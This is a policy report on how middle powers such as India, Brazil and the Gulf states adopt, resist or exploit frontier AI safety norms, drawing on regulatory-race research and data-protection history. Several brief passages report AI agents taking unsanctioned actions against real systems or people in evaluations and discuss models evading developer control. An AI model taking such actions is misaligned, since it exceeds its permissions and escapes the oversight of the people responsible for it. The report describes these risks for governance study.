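# Middle Powers' Regulatory Divergence and Global Coordination on Frontier AI Safety

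## What are frontier AI safety norms, and which countries are middle powers?

Frontier AI safety norms are expectations about what developers of the most capable AI models should do to prevent severe harm, for instance from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. Some are legal duties and others are voluntary promises by companies. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, but people use them almost everywhere, so whether the norms hold worldwide depends partly on governments that have no such company to regulate. Writers on AI policy call many of these countries middle powers. Seven of them (India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and South Africa) are emerging economies with enough people, money or regional influence that it matters whether they adopt the norms, block them,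 or try to profit from laxer rules.

### Why the place of training matters

A general-purpose AI model performs many different tasks, and other companies build products on it. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) explains that a model can be general without being near the frontier, because generality concerns the range of tasks a model performs, not how well it performs them compared with other models of its time.

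Training determines most of what a model can do, and every system built on the model inherits those capabilities. Schwab and colleagues add that a regulator who looks at one application cannot see them, since the same model serves many purposes. Their example is sexual imagery of children. The training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, but someone may then use the model to produce it in any country where the model is available. Similarly, a health regulator in Jakarta could check whether a diagnostic tool gives sound advice, but could not tell from the tool whether the underlying model would help a user design a pathogen.

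Developers keep changing models after the first training run, and they can filter a model's answers or withdraw it. Other firms can also adapt a model, though the European Union's rules treat most such changes as minor. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose AI, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on the original provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The decisions that matter most for severe risks therefore stay with a few developers, whom most of the world's governments can neither license nor tax.

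### The norms, one by one

The most basic norm is that a developer should assess severe risks before releasing a model. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models inside the company and send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months.

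Model evaluation provides the evidence for assessment. Testers try to find out what a model can do, often by trying to make it misbehave. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people in nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs. Whether outsiders must do the testing remains contested. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that legislators in California and New York proposed mandatory third-party evaluation and then removed it. California now asks large developers only to disclose how far third parties took part.

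A developer that follows the norms also publishes a safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities it would regard as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update to a scientific review that the UK government commissioned, counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one but leaves most of the content to them. A company chooses its own danger thresholds, but must publish them and follow its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security details.

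Incident reporting rules apply when these precautions fail. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the amending bill before the New York State Senate (2026), shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to compliance, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to fifteen for harm to health, rights or property, according to CSIS. The American definitions are narrow. California and New York count the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a critical incident only when it leads to death or injury. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to report near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that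 Schwab and colleagues cite.

Prohibited capabilities are the least developed norm. Supporters speak of red lines, things that no AI system should do or be able to do whatever the benefits. A ban may target what a system can do, what someone does with it, or the harm that results. Regulators can enforce a ban on a capability only by testing models before release, whereas a ban on a use requires them to police users. Existing law mostly bans uses. The EU, for example, forbids social scoring but does not forbid building a model that could do it. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, came closer to limiting models themselves, as it would have required developers to be able to shut them down fully. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills of California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

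Regulators also usually decide which developers the rules bind by setting a threshold of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. Developers can count these operations themselves and estimate the total before training starts. The EU treats 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25, the AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and so poses systemic risk, which means its provider must evaluate it, assess its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue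 above $500 million.

The difference is large in practice. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Both counts are probably too low because developers disclose little about their training runs. A deeper problem is that training compute only roughly indicates what a model can do. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. If he was right, a country with modest computing resources could host a developer whose models are dangerous but fall below every compute threshold.

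### What is law and what is voluntary

As of December 2026, few places have turned any of these norms into binding law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies.

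In the United States, frontier AI safety law comes from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July with an act that takes effect on the same day and goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* takes to mean every major frontier developer in the world.

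The federal government prefers voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register (2026) printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a scheme in June 2026 that lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The government's concern is narrower than California's, because a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities decides whether the scheme covers it. A December 2025 order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a bipartisan House draft would override state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

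China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require providers of many public-facing services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the assessment concerns the content the system produces, including on politics. Official guidance also covers loss of control and weapons risks, but in a non-binding framework.

There is therefore no single safety norm from which a middle power could diverge. The EU wants developers to guard against mass casualties, large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. American states cover only mass casualties, extreme damage and loss of control, while the White House wants early access and Beijing wants control over content. Still, CSIS found four measures in all nine of the frameworks it compared: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. None of the nine was Chinese, however,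 and CSIS also noted that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process that produced this agreement. These four measures, plus incident reporting, are the best available standard for judging middle powers, although it was made by Americans and Europeans.

### Which countries count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. They have defined the term by military and economic strength, regional influence, conduct in international organisations and how a country describes itself. Writers on AI have narrowed the term in two ways.

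Leicht bases his definition on economic advancement. In *The Awareness Gap*, an essay arguing that middle powers underestimate the pace of AI, he defines them as advanced economies without strong independent standing in AI, and offers the G20 minus the United States and China as a rough proxy. Schwab and colleagues base theirs on a country's position in AI. They define a middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model where it is developed, but whose market, regional influence or regulation still affects how people use the model and what its developer must show. They use California's threshold of 10^26 operations to define the frontier, which leaves France and Canada among the middle powers even though Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there.

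The two definitions overlap a good deal but differ on important cases. The G20 proxy excludes the United Arab Emirates, although Leicht himself credits the country with the only serious feat of AI geopolitics by any middle power, which was using its money and energy to negotiate a change in American chip export rules. The proxy also excludes Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft laws contain some of the most demanding duties on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found in their sample. A country matters to whether safety rules hold worldwide if it can affect how models that others build are used and governed, and wealth is only one source of that influence. From here on, "middle power" therefore has the positional sense, with infrastructure such as data centres added as a possible source of influence.

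This definition also has weaknesses. It relies on outside estimates of training compute, and a country could leave the category within a year or two if a local company trained a large enough model. It also depends on where a developer is headquartered, so a country would remain a middle power even if an American company trained a frontier model there.

The table gives the seven focus countries, with rounded estimates for 2025 and GDP at market exchange rates.

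| Country | Population | GDP | AI assets | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | $4.1 trillion | Software workforce, huge user base, state-subsidised chips | US models, cloud services and chips |
| Brazil | 213 million | $2.3 trillion | Latin America's largest market, mostly renewable electricity | US models and cloud services |
| Indonesia | 286 million | $1.4 trillion | South-East Asia's largest market, nickel | Foreign models, cloud services and investment |
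| Saudi Arabia | 35 million | $1.3 trillion | State capital, cheap energy, the state-backed AI company Humain | US permission to import chips |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 million | $0.6 trillion | State capital, energy, large data centres, its own Falcon models | US permission to import chips |
| Türkiye | 88 million | $1.6 trillion | Engineers, defence and drone industry | Foreign models and chips |
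| South Africa | 65 million | $0.4 trillion | Africa's leading data-centre market, platinum-group metals | Foreign models and cloud services |

The entries in the right-hand column are more alike than those in the other columns. Dependence on American technology became a practical problem for foreign governments in June 2026, when Washington ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Washington later lifted the order, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes it as a reminder that much of the world depends on the whims of the US government. A government that fears losing access has reason both to avoid quarrels with Washington over safety rules and to look for suppliers elsewhere.

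### How to tell adopting, resisting and arbitrage apart

A country adopts a norm when it makes the norm part of its own rules. The strongest evidence would be a legal duty in force that binds the model's developer, together with an authority that has used its power to act on a breach. A national strategy that praises risk assessment or a signature on a summit declaration is much weaker evidence, because neither requires much of a government.

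Resisting a norm means refusing or blocking it. Resistance tends to leave a public record, as when a government declines to sign, demands the deletion of a clause, or withholds consent where a decision must be unanimous. A government's reasons matter as much as its vote. Given who helped draft the existing frameworks, a government might reject a text it would have accepted had it helped write it, and that objection is easier to address than an objection to testing models at all. Resistance is not limited to middle powers, as Washington's campaign against state laws shows.

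Arbitrage, attracting business by offering laxer rules than others, is the hardest of the three to establish. Most countries have no rules for frontier developers, so the absence of a law doesn't prove intent. A new data centre in the Gulf doesn't prove it either, because cheap energy and state money could explain it even under strict regulation. Better evidence would be a ministry that advertises an exemption, or a developer that moves work abroad after a rule at home makes it expensive. The developer would also need to gain something by moving. A company that trains a model in Riyadh and sells it in Paris has the same EU obligations as if it had trained the model in California, so the laxer rule is worth little to it unless it is willing to give up European customers.

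The same government can do all three at once, for instance by requiring incident reports, opposing compute thresholds in an international text and promising light regulation to a data-centre investor. It therefore makes more sense to ask how a country treats each norm than to put the country into one camp.

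## How can a country without a frontier developer weaken coordination?

Whether a lax government harms people abroad depends on what kind of good safety is. A good is public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude them. A low risk of an AI-assisted epidemic is a public good because it protects people in Brazil whether or not Brazil helped lower it. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the effort to others, and there is no world government to compel it to contribute.

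### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by whether their supply depends on the single best effort, the total effort of all countries, or the weakest link, meaning the country that does least. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives polio vaccines as an example of the first type, since Americans developed them for American patients and everyone else could then use them. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, because a tonne cut in one country helps as much as a tonne cut in another. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, since one country that fails to eliminate it leaves all the others exposed. Helping the weakest countries can save far more than it costs. By the figures Barrett cites, a one-time outlay of about $100 million to finish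 eradicating smallpox saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, though voluntary contributions were still meagre.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the typology to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They classify breakthroughs in safety techniques as best effort, shared assessment standards as total effort, and basic monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy AI as weakest link. This is a useful start, but most frontier safety norms combine more than one of these types.

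For example, finding out how to train a model safely depends on the best effort, because every developer can use a technique that one laboratory publishes. Applying the technique in each training run depends on the weakest link, but only among those able to train a frontier model. Nobody trains frontier models in Türkiye, so it cannot be the weakest link. A ban on training models with certain capabilities belongs to another of Barrett's categories, mutual restraint. It also depends only on states with the capacity to train such models, each of which would like the others to hold back while it goes ahead.

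The security of model weights also depends on the weakest link, which can be in a country without a frontier developer. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, from any place that holds them. If a developer keeps a copy in a data centre in Abu Dhabi to serve customers nearby, that site's security matters as much as the security at headquarters.

Control of misuse after release depends on how the company releases the model. When users can reach it only through the developer's servers, the developer's filters work in every country, and protection depends mostly on one company. When the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them, and protection falls to police forces, laboratories and health services around the world. Their efforts roughly add up against fraud but not against a released pathogen, and Barrett counts defence against bioterrorism among the weakest-link goods.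 He also recalls that China kept the SARS outbreak secret, which let it spread, although international rules at the time required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever. A government that learned of a serious AI incident and kept quiet could do similar harm even if its country had no AI developer.

Compute monitoring, or oversight of the chips that developers train on, is at first a total-effort good, because inspectors learn more from each data centre they can see. It becomes a weakest-link good once one place has enough unmonitored chips for a frontier training run. By this reasoning, a country with only a few hundred advanced chips would hardly weaken monitoring by staying outside it, but a Gulf state with a very large data centre might weaken it a great deal.

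### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, five countries, A to E, have safety efforts of 9, 9, 3, 2 and 1 out of ten. A hosts 60% of the world's frontier training, B 35% and C 5%, while D and E host none. The table compares the results when every country counts equally, when countries are weighted by their share of training, and after a fifth of the world's training moves from A to E.

| What the good depends on | Countries count equally | Weighted by training | After a fifth of training moves to E |
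|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total effort, as an average | 4.8 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The weighted average is (0.60 × 9) + (0.35 × 9) + (0.05 × 3) = 8.7. If C, D and E cut their effort to zero, it would fall only to 8.55, whereas the unweighted average would fall from 4.8 to 3.6. These three countries therefore have little effect on total effort as long as training stays where it is. Under the weakest-link measure, C's effort of 3 determines the outcome even though C hosts only a twentieth of the training. D and E don't count because they host none.

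When training moves to E, the average falls to 7.1 and the weakest link is back at 1. This assumes that the developer lowers its effort to match its new host's, which it may be unable to do if it still wants customers in A. The example also weights countries only by training. To assess the security of model weights, one would count the places that hold copies, and to assess compute monitoring, the places that hold chips. On either measure, E's weight might be above zero.

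### How divergence could do harm

A country without a frontier developer can weaken coordination most directly by refusing consent in a body that decides by consensus. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, warns that the United Nations' consensus process may produce only the lowest common denominator on AI, a criticism already made of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. A veto does damage only if the blocked text would otherwise have changed the behaviour of the states that host developers. Chatham House gives reasons to doubt that it would, since the United States sees no need for an international agreement to restrain companies that it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights. As long as both refuse such commitments, an Indian or Saudi objection does little damage.

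If some governments blocked an agreement by refusing to join, willing states could still sign a separate one among themselves. An international body can also treat silence as consent. The World Health Organization's health regulations bind every member that does not expressly reject them, so a reluctant government can opt out without stopping the rest.

Divergence can also show that many governments don't see a rule as their own. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that emissions limits would hold back their industrialisation and won the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". They expect similar suspicion that AI safety requirements will slow poorer countries' access to the technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also lists dominance by technologically advanced countries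 as a problem, and proposes transparent decision-making modelled on dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization.

This loss of legitimacy causes harm only if the offended governments withhold something the rules depend on, such as incident reports, access to data centres or help in prosecuting misuse. They have little to withhold over training itself. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's observation that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. When governments with little leverage stay out of a regime, they can make it less fair without making it much less effective, at least until it depends on their territory. Giving them a real share in drafting the rules, or in the benefits of AI, might remove their objection.

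A great power may also use other countries' lax rules as a reason not to bind itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from the American debate. OpenAI warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defended the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI by complaining that it had hamstrung American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same to its own. Industry testimony mentions Dubai as a place founders might move to, but the argument relies mainly on competition with China.

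There is a precedent in climate policy. In the Byrd-Hagel resolution of 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. The United States then stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which had those terms, and Barrett notes that Australia also declined to ratify while Canada hesitated before joining. Nobody can know how the Senate would have voted on a treaty that bound everyone, and any claim about AI faces the same difficulty. Other countries' lack of commitments matters as an excuse only if Washington or Beijing would otherwise have accepted limits, and both seem to have sufficient reasons of their own not to. If they did want a deal, they could agree limits on the most dangerous activities between themselves, because no middle power hosts a rival frontier developer.

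Divergent demands from regulators could also do harm by taking up the time of people who do safety work. This would happen only if the demands conflicted or were so numerous that staff filled in forms instead of testing models. A conflict would arise if, for example, one regulator required test results on weapons capabilities that another country's security law barred the company from sending abroad. Differences alone are not enough, since a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has usually met California's 15-day deadline too. A country with a small market has limited power to impose conflicting or excessive demands, because the developer can leave.

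Companies also push against fragmentation. *The Race to the Middle* (2025), a law review article on American states, argues that states often converge on mainstream rules, partly because corporations want familiar rules and because compatible rules become more valuable as more states adopt them. But governments sometimes prefer to be different. Barrett gives the example of Europe and North America, which adopted separate television standards because a smaller market with less competition can be more profitable. A government that wanted to shelter a local AI company would have the same motive.

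The remaining route is leakage, the movement of a regulated activity to a place where the rule does not apply. Blomquist and colleagues call it "regulatory flight" when AI developers do it. It happens only if complying with the rule costs more than moving, the activity can be moved, and moving frees the company from the rule. The last condition fails for EU rules if the company wants European customers. Whether AI computing can be moved depends on chips, electricity and export permits.

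Studies of carbon prices, where economists have looked for leakage longest, have mixed results. Umweltbundesamt's *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, reports that most studies of past policies found limited evidence of leakage, which it attributes to low carbon prices, protective measures by governments and the difficulty of moving factories. But *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, found that investment moved in response to the EU's carbon market and China's pilot schemes. *Environmental policy and investment location* (2025) found that companies with more energy-intensive technology are more likely to invest outside the EU's scheme. The limited leakage so far may therefore be due as much to low carbon prices as to companies' reluctance to move.

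### Do countries race to the bottom?

Leakage would be more serious if governments responded by cutting their own standards, one after another, until all were laxer than any of them wanted. Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* describes how such a race could start. A government may lower standards to attract capital or to stop it from leaving, or companies may win the cut by threatening to leave, even if none of them relocates.

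In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. In their account, a regulatory race requires firms to move because regulation differs, and governments to shape their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions rarely hold. Where rules did converge, governments had more often harmonised them deliberately or imitated one another.

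Holzinger and Sommerer tested the theory by counting legal changes to 17 environmental measures in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005. Of the 918 changes they recorded, 865 were upward, including first-time standards, and 53 were downward. Sixteen of the 53 came from a new procedure for measuring car exhaust and did not really loosen the rules. This is strong evidence against a general race to the bottom, but most of the countries were European, many could harmonise their rules through the EU, and none of the seven focus countries was in the sample. *The Environment and Globalization*, a broader survey, also found little statistical evidence that openness to trade undermines environmental regulation on average across countries.

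Laws can stay strict while enforcement slackens, and the evidence on enforcement is less reassuring. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) examined how American states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. States did react to their competitors, but they did not follow the lopsided pattern that the theory predicts, in which states relax enforcement when rivals are laxer but don't change it when rivals are stricter. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (Konisky and Woods) later studied air pollution and surface mining over 35 years and did find that pattern. A race to the bottom among middle powers might therefore appear in enforcement before it appears in statutes.

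Corporate tax is the clearest case of a race to the bottom. The average statutory rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019 across the jurisdictions covered by the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2025* (2025). Devereux and Loretz (2012), in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, found evidence of competition mostly within the European Union, apparently led by small countries. The decline has stopped for now, with the average at around 21.2% since 2020, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

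The difference between tax and environmental rules probably depends on how much money companies can save and how easily they can move. A tax cut benefits every profitable company, and a company can often move its profits on paper without moving its staff or factories. Environmental rules cost most industries too little to justify a move. Holzinger and Sommerer cite one study in which lax rules attracted American investment in heavily polluting industries but made no significant difference in cleaner ones.

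Frontier safety norms currently look closer to the environmental case. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will have $527 billion in capital spending in 2026, and a safety framework and a team of testers cost little by comparison. A rule that delayed a release by six months or banned a valuable capability would cost far more, and the tax comparison might then fit better.

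The type of rule matters as well. Holzinger and Sommerer distinguish product standards from process standards, which govern how companies make products. A large market can enforce a product standard by keeping out goods that fail it, and when California tightened its limits on car exhaust, most American states soon followed. The AI laws of the EU and California work partly in this way. Rules about how a company trains a model, or uses it internally before release, resemble process standards. Regulators have no product to stop at the border, and many scholars expect competition to push such rules towards the lowest level. That is a concern because a model could escape control during training or internal use.

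According to Chatham House, fear of losing access to frontier technology has reduced middle powers' appetite for strict governance. This can keep standards low even if no company relocates. The theory of regulatory races does not account for this pressure.

### The case for letting rules differ

If every country adopts the same rule, they can all make the same mistake. Barrett gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which became a standard without anyone agreeing on it and persists because people who know it are unlikely to switch. The economic historian Paul David argued that it survives even though a change would make everyone better off. Frontier AI rules could get stuck in a similar way. If every country copied California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and Governor Newsom was right that smaller models can be just as dangerous, every regulator would overlook the same models. A country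 that used a different test, such as what a model can do or how many people use it, would at least give the others something to compare with their own rules.

The history of other technologies also supports regulatory diversity. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules often began as national or regional responses to local accidents, and only later contributed to international standards. On this view, Kenya's and Nigeria's demanding draft laws are trials that other countries can learn from, and a premature global text might have prevented them.

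Many of the differences also have little to do with frontier safety. In a review of environmental federalism, the economist Wallace Oates argued that central governments should set standards for "national" pollutants, while local governments keep an important role in setting others under certain circumstances. By analogy, whether a model can help someone design a pathogen concerns every country, but whether a bank in Jakarta may use it to decide on loans is mainly Indonesia's business. Differences between India's and Brazil's lending rules don't make people elsewhere less safe.

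Weak rules on the uses of AI, without rules on the models themselves, could make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a game between a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. In this game, a weak safety requirement that binds only the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no requirement at all, probably because the creator can do less safety work when the law obliges the specialist to make up the shortfall. This result is theoretical and depends on how the two companies share costs and revenue. A country with a small market may also have too little influence on the creator for the effect to matter.

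Distance from both great powers could even help coordination. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, which creates an opening for technologically capable states with ties to both. Such a state can delay its commitments, align with each side selectively, and translate between their rules through certification and audits. A government that had adopted Washington's rules would be poorly suited to this role. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, and only India is among the seven focus countries. The role also requires technical institutions that both rivals trust, which may be hard for a country still building its first AI regulator to provide.

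The case for experimentation depends on someone recording the results and on being able to reverse a mistake. Both are plausible for audit rules, reporting deadlines and most rules about uses, which a government can repeal if they work badly, but much less plausible for the weakest-link norms. For example, governments have little reason to try lax security at a data centre that holds model weights, because stolen weights can't be recovered.

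## What does middle powers' record in data governance show?

Middle powers have dealt with imported digital rules before. Between 2013 and 2023, all seven focus countries passed a general law on personal data, most of them modelled on European law. Enough time has passed to see what each government copied, what it left out and whom it has punished. The main model for the recent laws is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, gives those people rights over it, and lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

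### How European data rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) summarises the two forms she distinguishes. In the de facto form, foreign companies follow EU rules although their own country's law has not changed. For instance, a software company in Bengaluru might give all its customers European privacy rights because running two systems would cost more. In the de jure form, other governments change their laws to follow the EU's. Bradford gives three reasons: they want data to flow freely to and from the EU, their international companies already comply, or they regard the GDPR as the gold standard.

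The EU can reward such copying directly. The GDPR restricts sending personal data abroad, but the European Commission can decide that another country's protection is "adequate", meaning about as good as the EU's own. Companies can then send data there without extra safeguards such as special contracts.

Most countries now have a data protection law. *172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) counts every country that has passed one since Sweden did in 1973, an average of 3.3 a year, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' directory, which is limited to comprehensive laws, lists 144 countries (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). Growth was fast in Africa, where at least 33 of 54 countries had a law at the beginning of 2022, up from half in early 2020, according to UN figures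 in MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concluded, for the first time in a series of assessments that began in 2011, that governments now do more by amending old laws than by passing first ones, because so few countries are left without one.

It is less clear how much of this the EU caused. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributes most of the legal copying to the appeal of the European model, which began with a Council of Europe convention in 1981 and an EU directive in 1995. It credits the GDPR itself with legal changes in more than five countries, a small number compared with Greenleaf's 172. CEPA, a policy institute that maps GDPR-style laws, thinks governments copied partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. Those motives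 are hard to separate, since countries that share Europe's concerns often trade heavily with Europe too. But by January 2026 the EU had given an adequacy decision to only one of the seven focus countries, so the other six could at most hope for market access.

### Brazil: a weak regulator that grew

Brazil is the exception. Its General Data Protection Law (LGPD) dates from August 2018. The European Commission recognised Brazil's data protection as adequate on 26 January 2026, and Brazil recognised the EU's a day later (Digby, Freitas and Eskudlark, *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil*). The EU's board of data protection regulators had stressed how closely the Brazilian framework follows the GDPR (Kanstinger 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). However, the LGPD's penalties are lower than the GDPR's, with fines capped at 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil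 and at 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per infringement. The law also excludes data that the state processes only for public security or defence.

For several years hardly anyone enforced the law. *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), published by the regulator, the ANPD, explains why. A temporary decree created the ANPD in December 2018, but it began work only in November 2020, when its first president took office. It had 36 posts, all its staff were on loan from other public bodies, and it sat inside the office of Brazil's president, which controlled its budget. It became a separate legal entity in 2022. In September 2025 the government turned it into a regulatory agency, a change that Congress confirmed in February 2026 along with 200 permanent specialist posts.

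Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) gained the power to impose sanctions in August 2021 and issued its first fine in July 2023. Hogan Lovells' *The Brazilian Data Protection Authority has published its first sanction* reports that the regulator fined Telekall Infoservice, a small telemarketing company, 14,400 reais (about $3,000) after it offered voters' phone numbers for use in election campaigns. *Relatório das decisões da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, the law firm TozziniFreire's review of 2023 and 2024, lists Telekall as the only company the regulator had pursued, alongside seven public bodies, including the health ministry and the national social security institute. Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) does not let the regulator fine public bodies, so they received warnings and orders.

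That changed in 2026. Palhares (2026), in *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, counted 24 sanction cases opened by the end of July. Palhares, a lawyer who advises companies, complains that the agency now goes beyond the written law. In one case it objected that users needed too many clicks to find the name of a company's data protection officer, though no rule sets a maximum. On 25 August 2026 the agency fined TikTok 153.7 million reais for mishandling the data of children and adolescents, more than ten thousand times the Telekall fine. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, agreed to a plan to correct the violations (ANPD, 2026). The company had ten working days to appeal, according to O Dia's *Agência multa TikTok em R$ 153,7 milhões por falha na proteção* (2026).

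The larger budget and staff probably helped, although most of the new employees were not due to start until 2026. Politics may have mattered as much, because Congress had just passed a law to protect children online and the government had put the agency in charge of it. The agency is still far behind. When its first president left in November 2026, 28 sanction cases were pending, 78% of the total, and several essential rules under the LGPD were still missing, according to *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026).

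### India: quick on localisation, slow on privacy

India began with its own rule, an April 2018 central bank order that payment companies store all their payment data only in India, with a copy allowed abroad for the foreign part of a transaction. Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gives the reason as "unfettered supervisory access" and sets a deadline of six months, followed by an audit. A legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country is called data localisation. When companies asked for clarifications, the bank answered in Reserve Bank of India's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) that the order covered every operator it had authorised. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India for failing to comply. It lifted the ban in June 2022, according to Amritt's *India's Central Bank Lifts Business Restrictions on Mastercard*.

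India's general privacy law took much longer. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, and an expert committee led by a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, proposed a draft bill in July 2018. The government brought a revised bill to parliament in December 2019 and withdrew it in August 2022. The minister responsible explained that a parliamentary committee had asked for 81 amendments to the 99-section bill (Scroll, *Personal Data Protection Bill withdrawn after parliamentary panel recommends 81 amendments*). Parliament passed a new, shorter bill in August 2023. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (Surya, 2023) compares the versions for PRS, an Indian research institute that briefs legislators. The table shows how four provisions changed.

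| | Draft of 2018 | Bill of 2019 | Bill of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data abroad | Copy of all personal data stays in India; critical data never leaves | Copy of sensitive data stays; critical data never leaves | Allowed, except to countries the government names |
| Exempting security agencies | Only under a law, and only if necessary and proportionate | By government order, with safeguards and oversight | By government notification, with no safeguards required |
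| Right to move one's data and to be forgotten | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compensation for harm | Yes | Yes | No |

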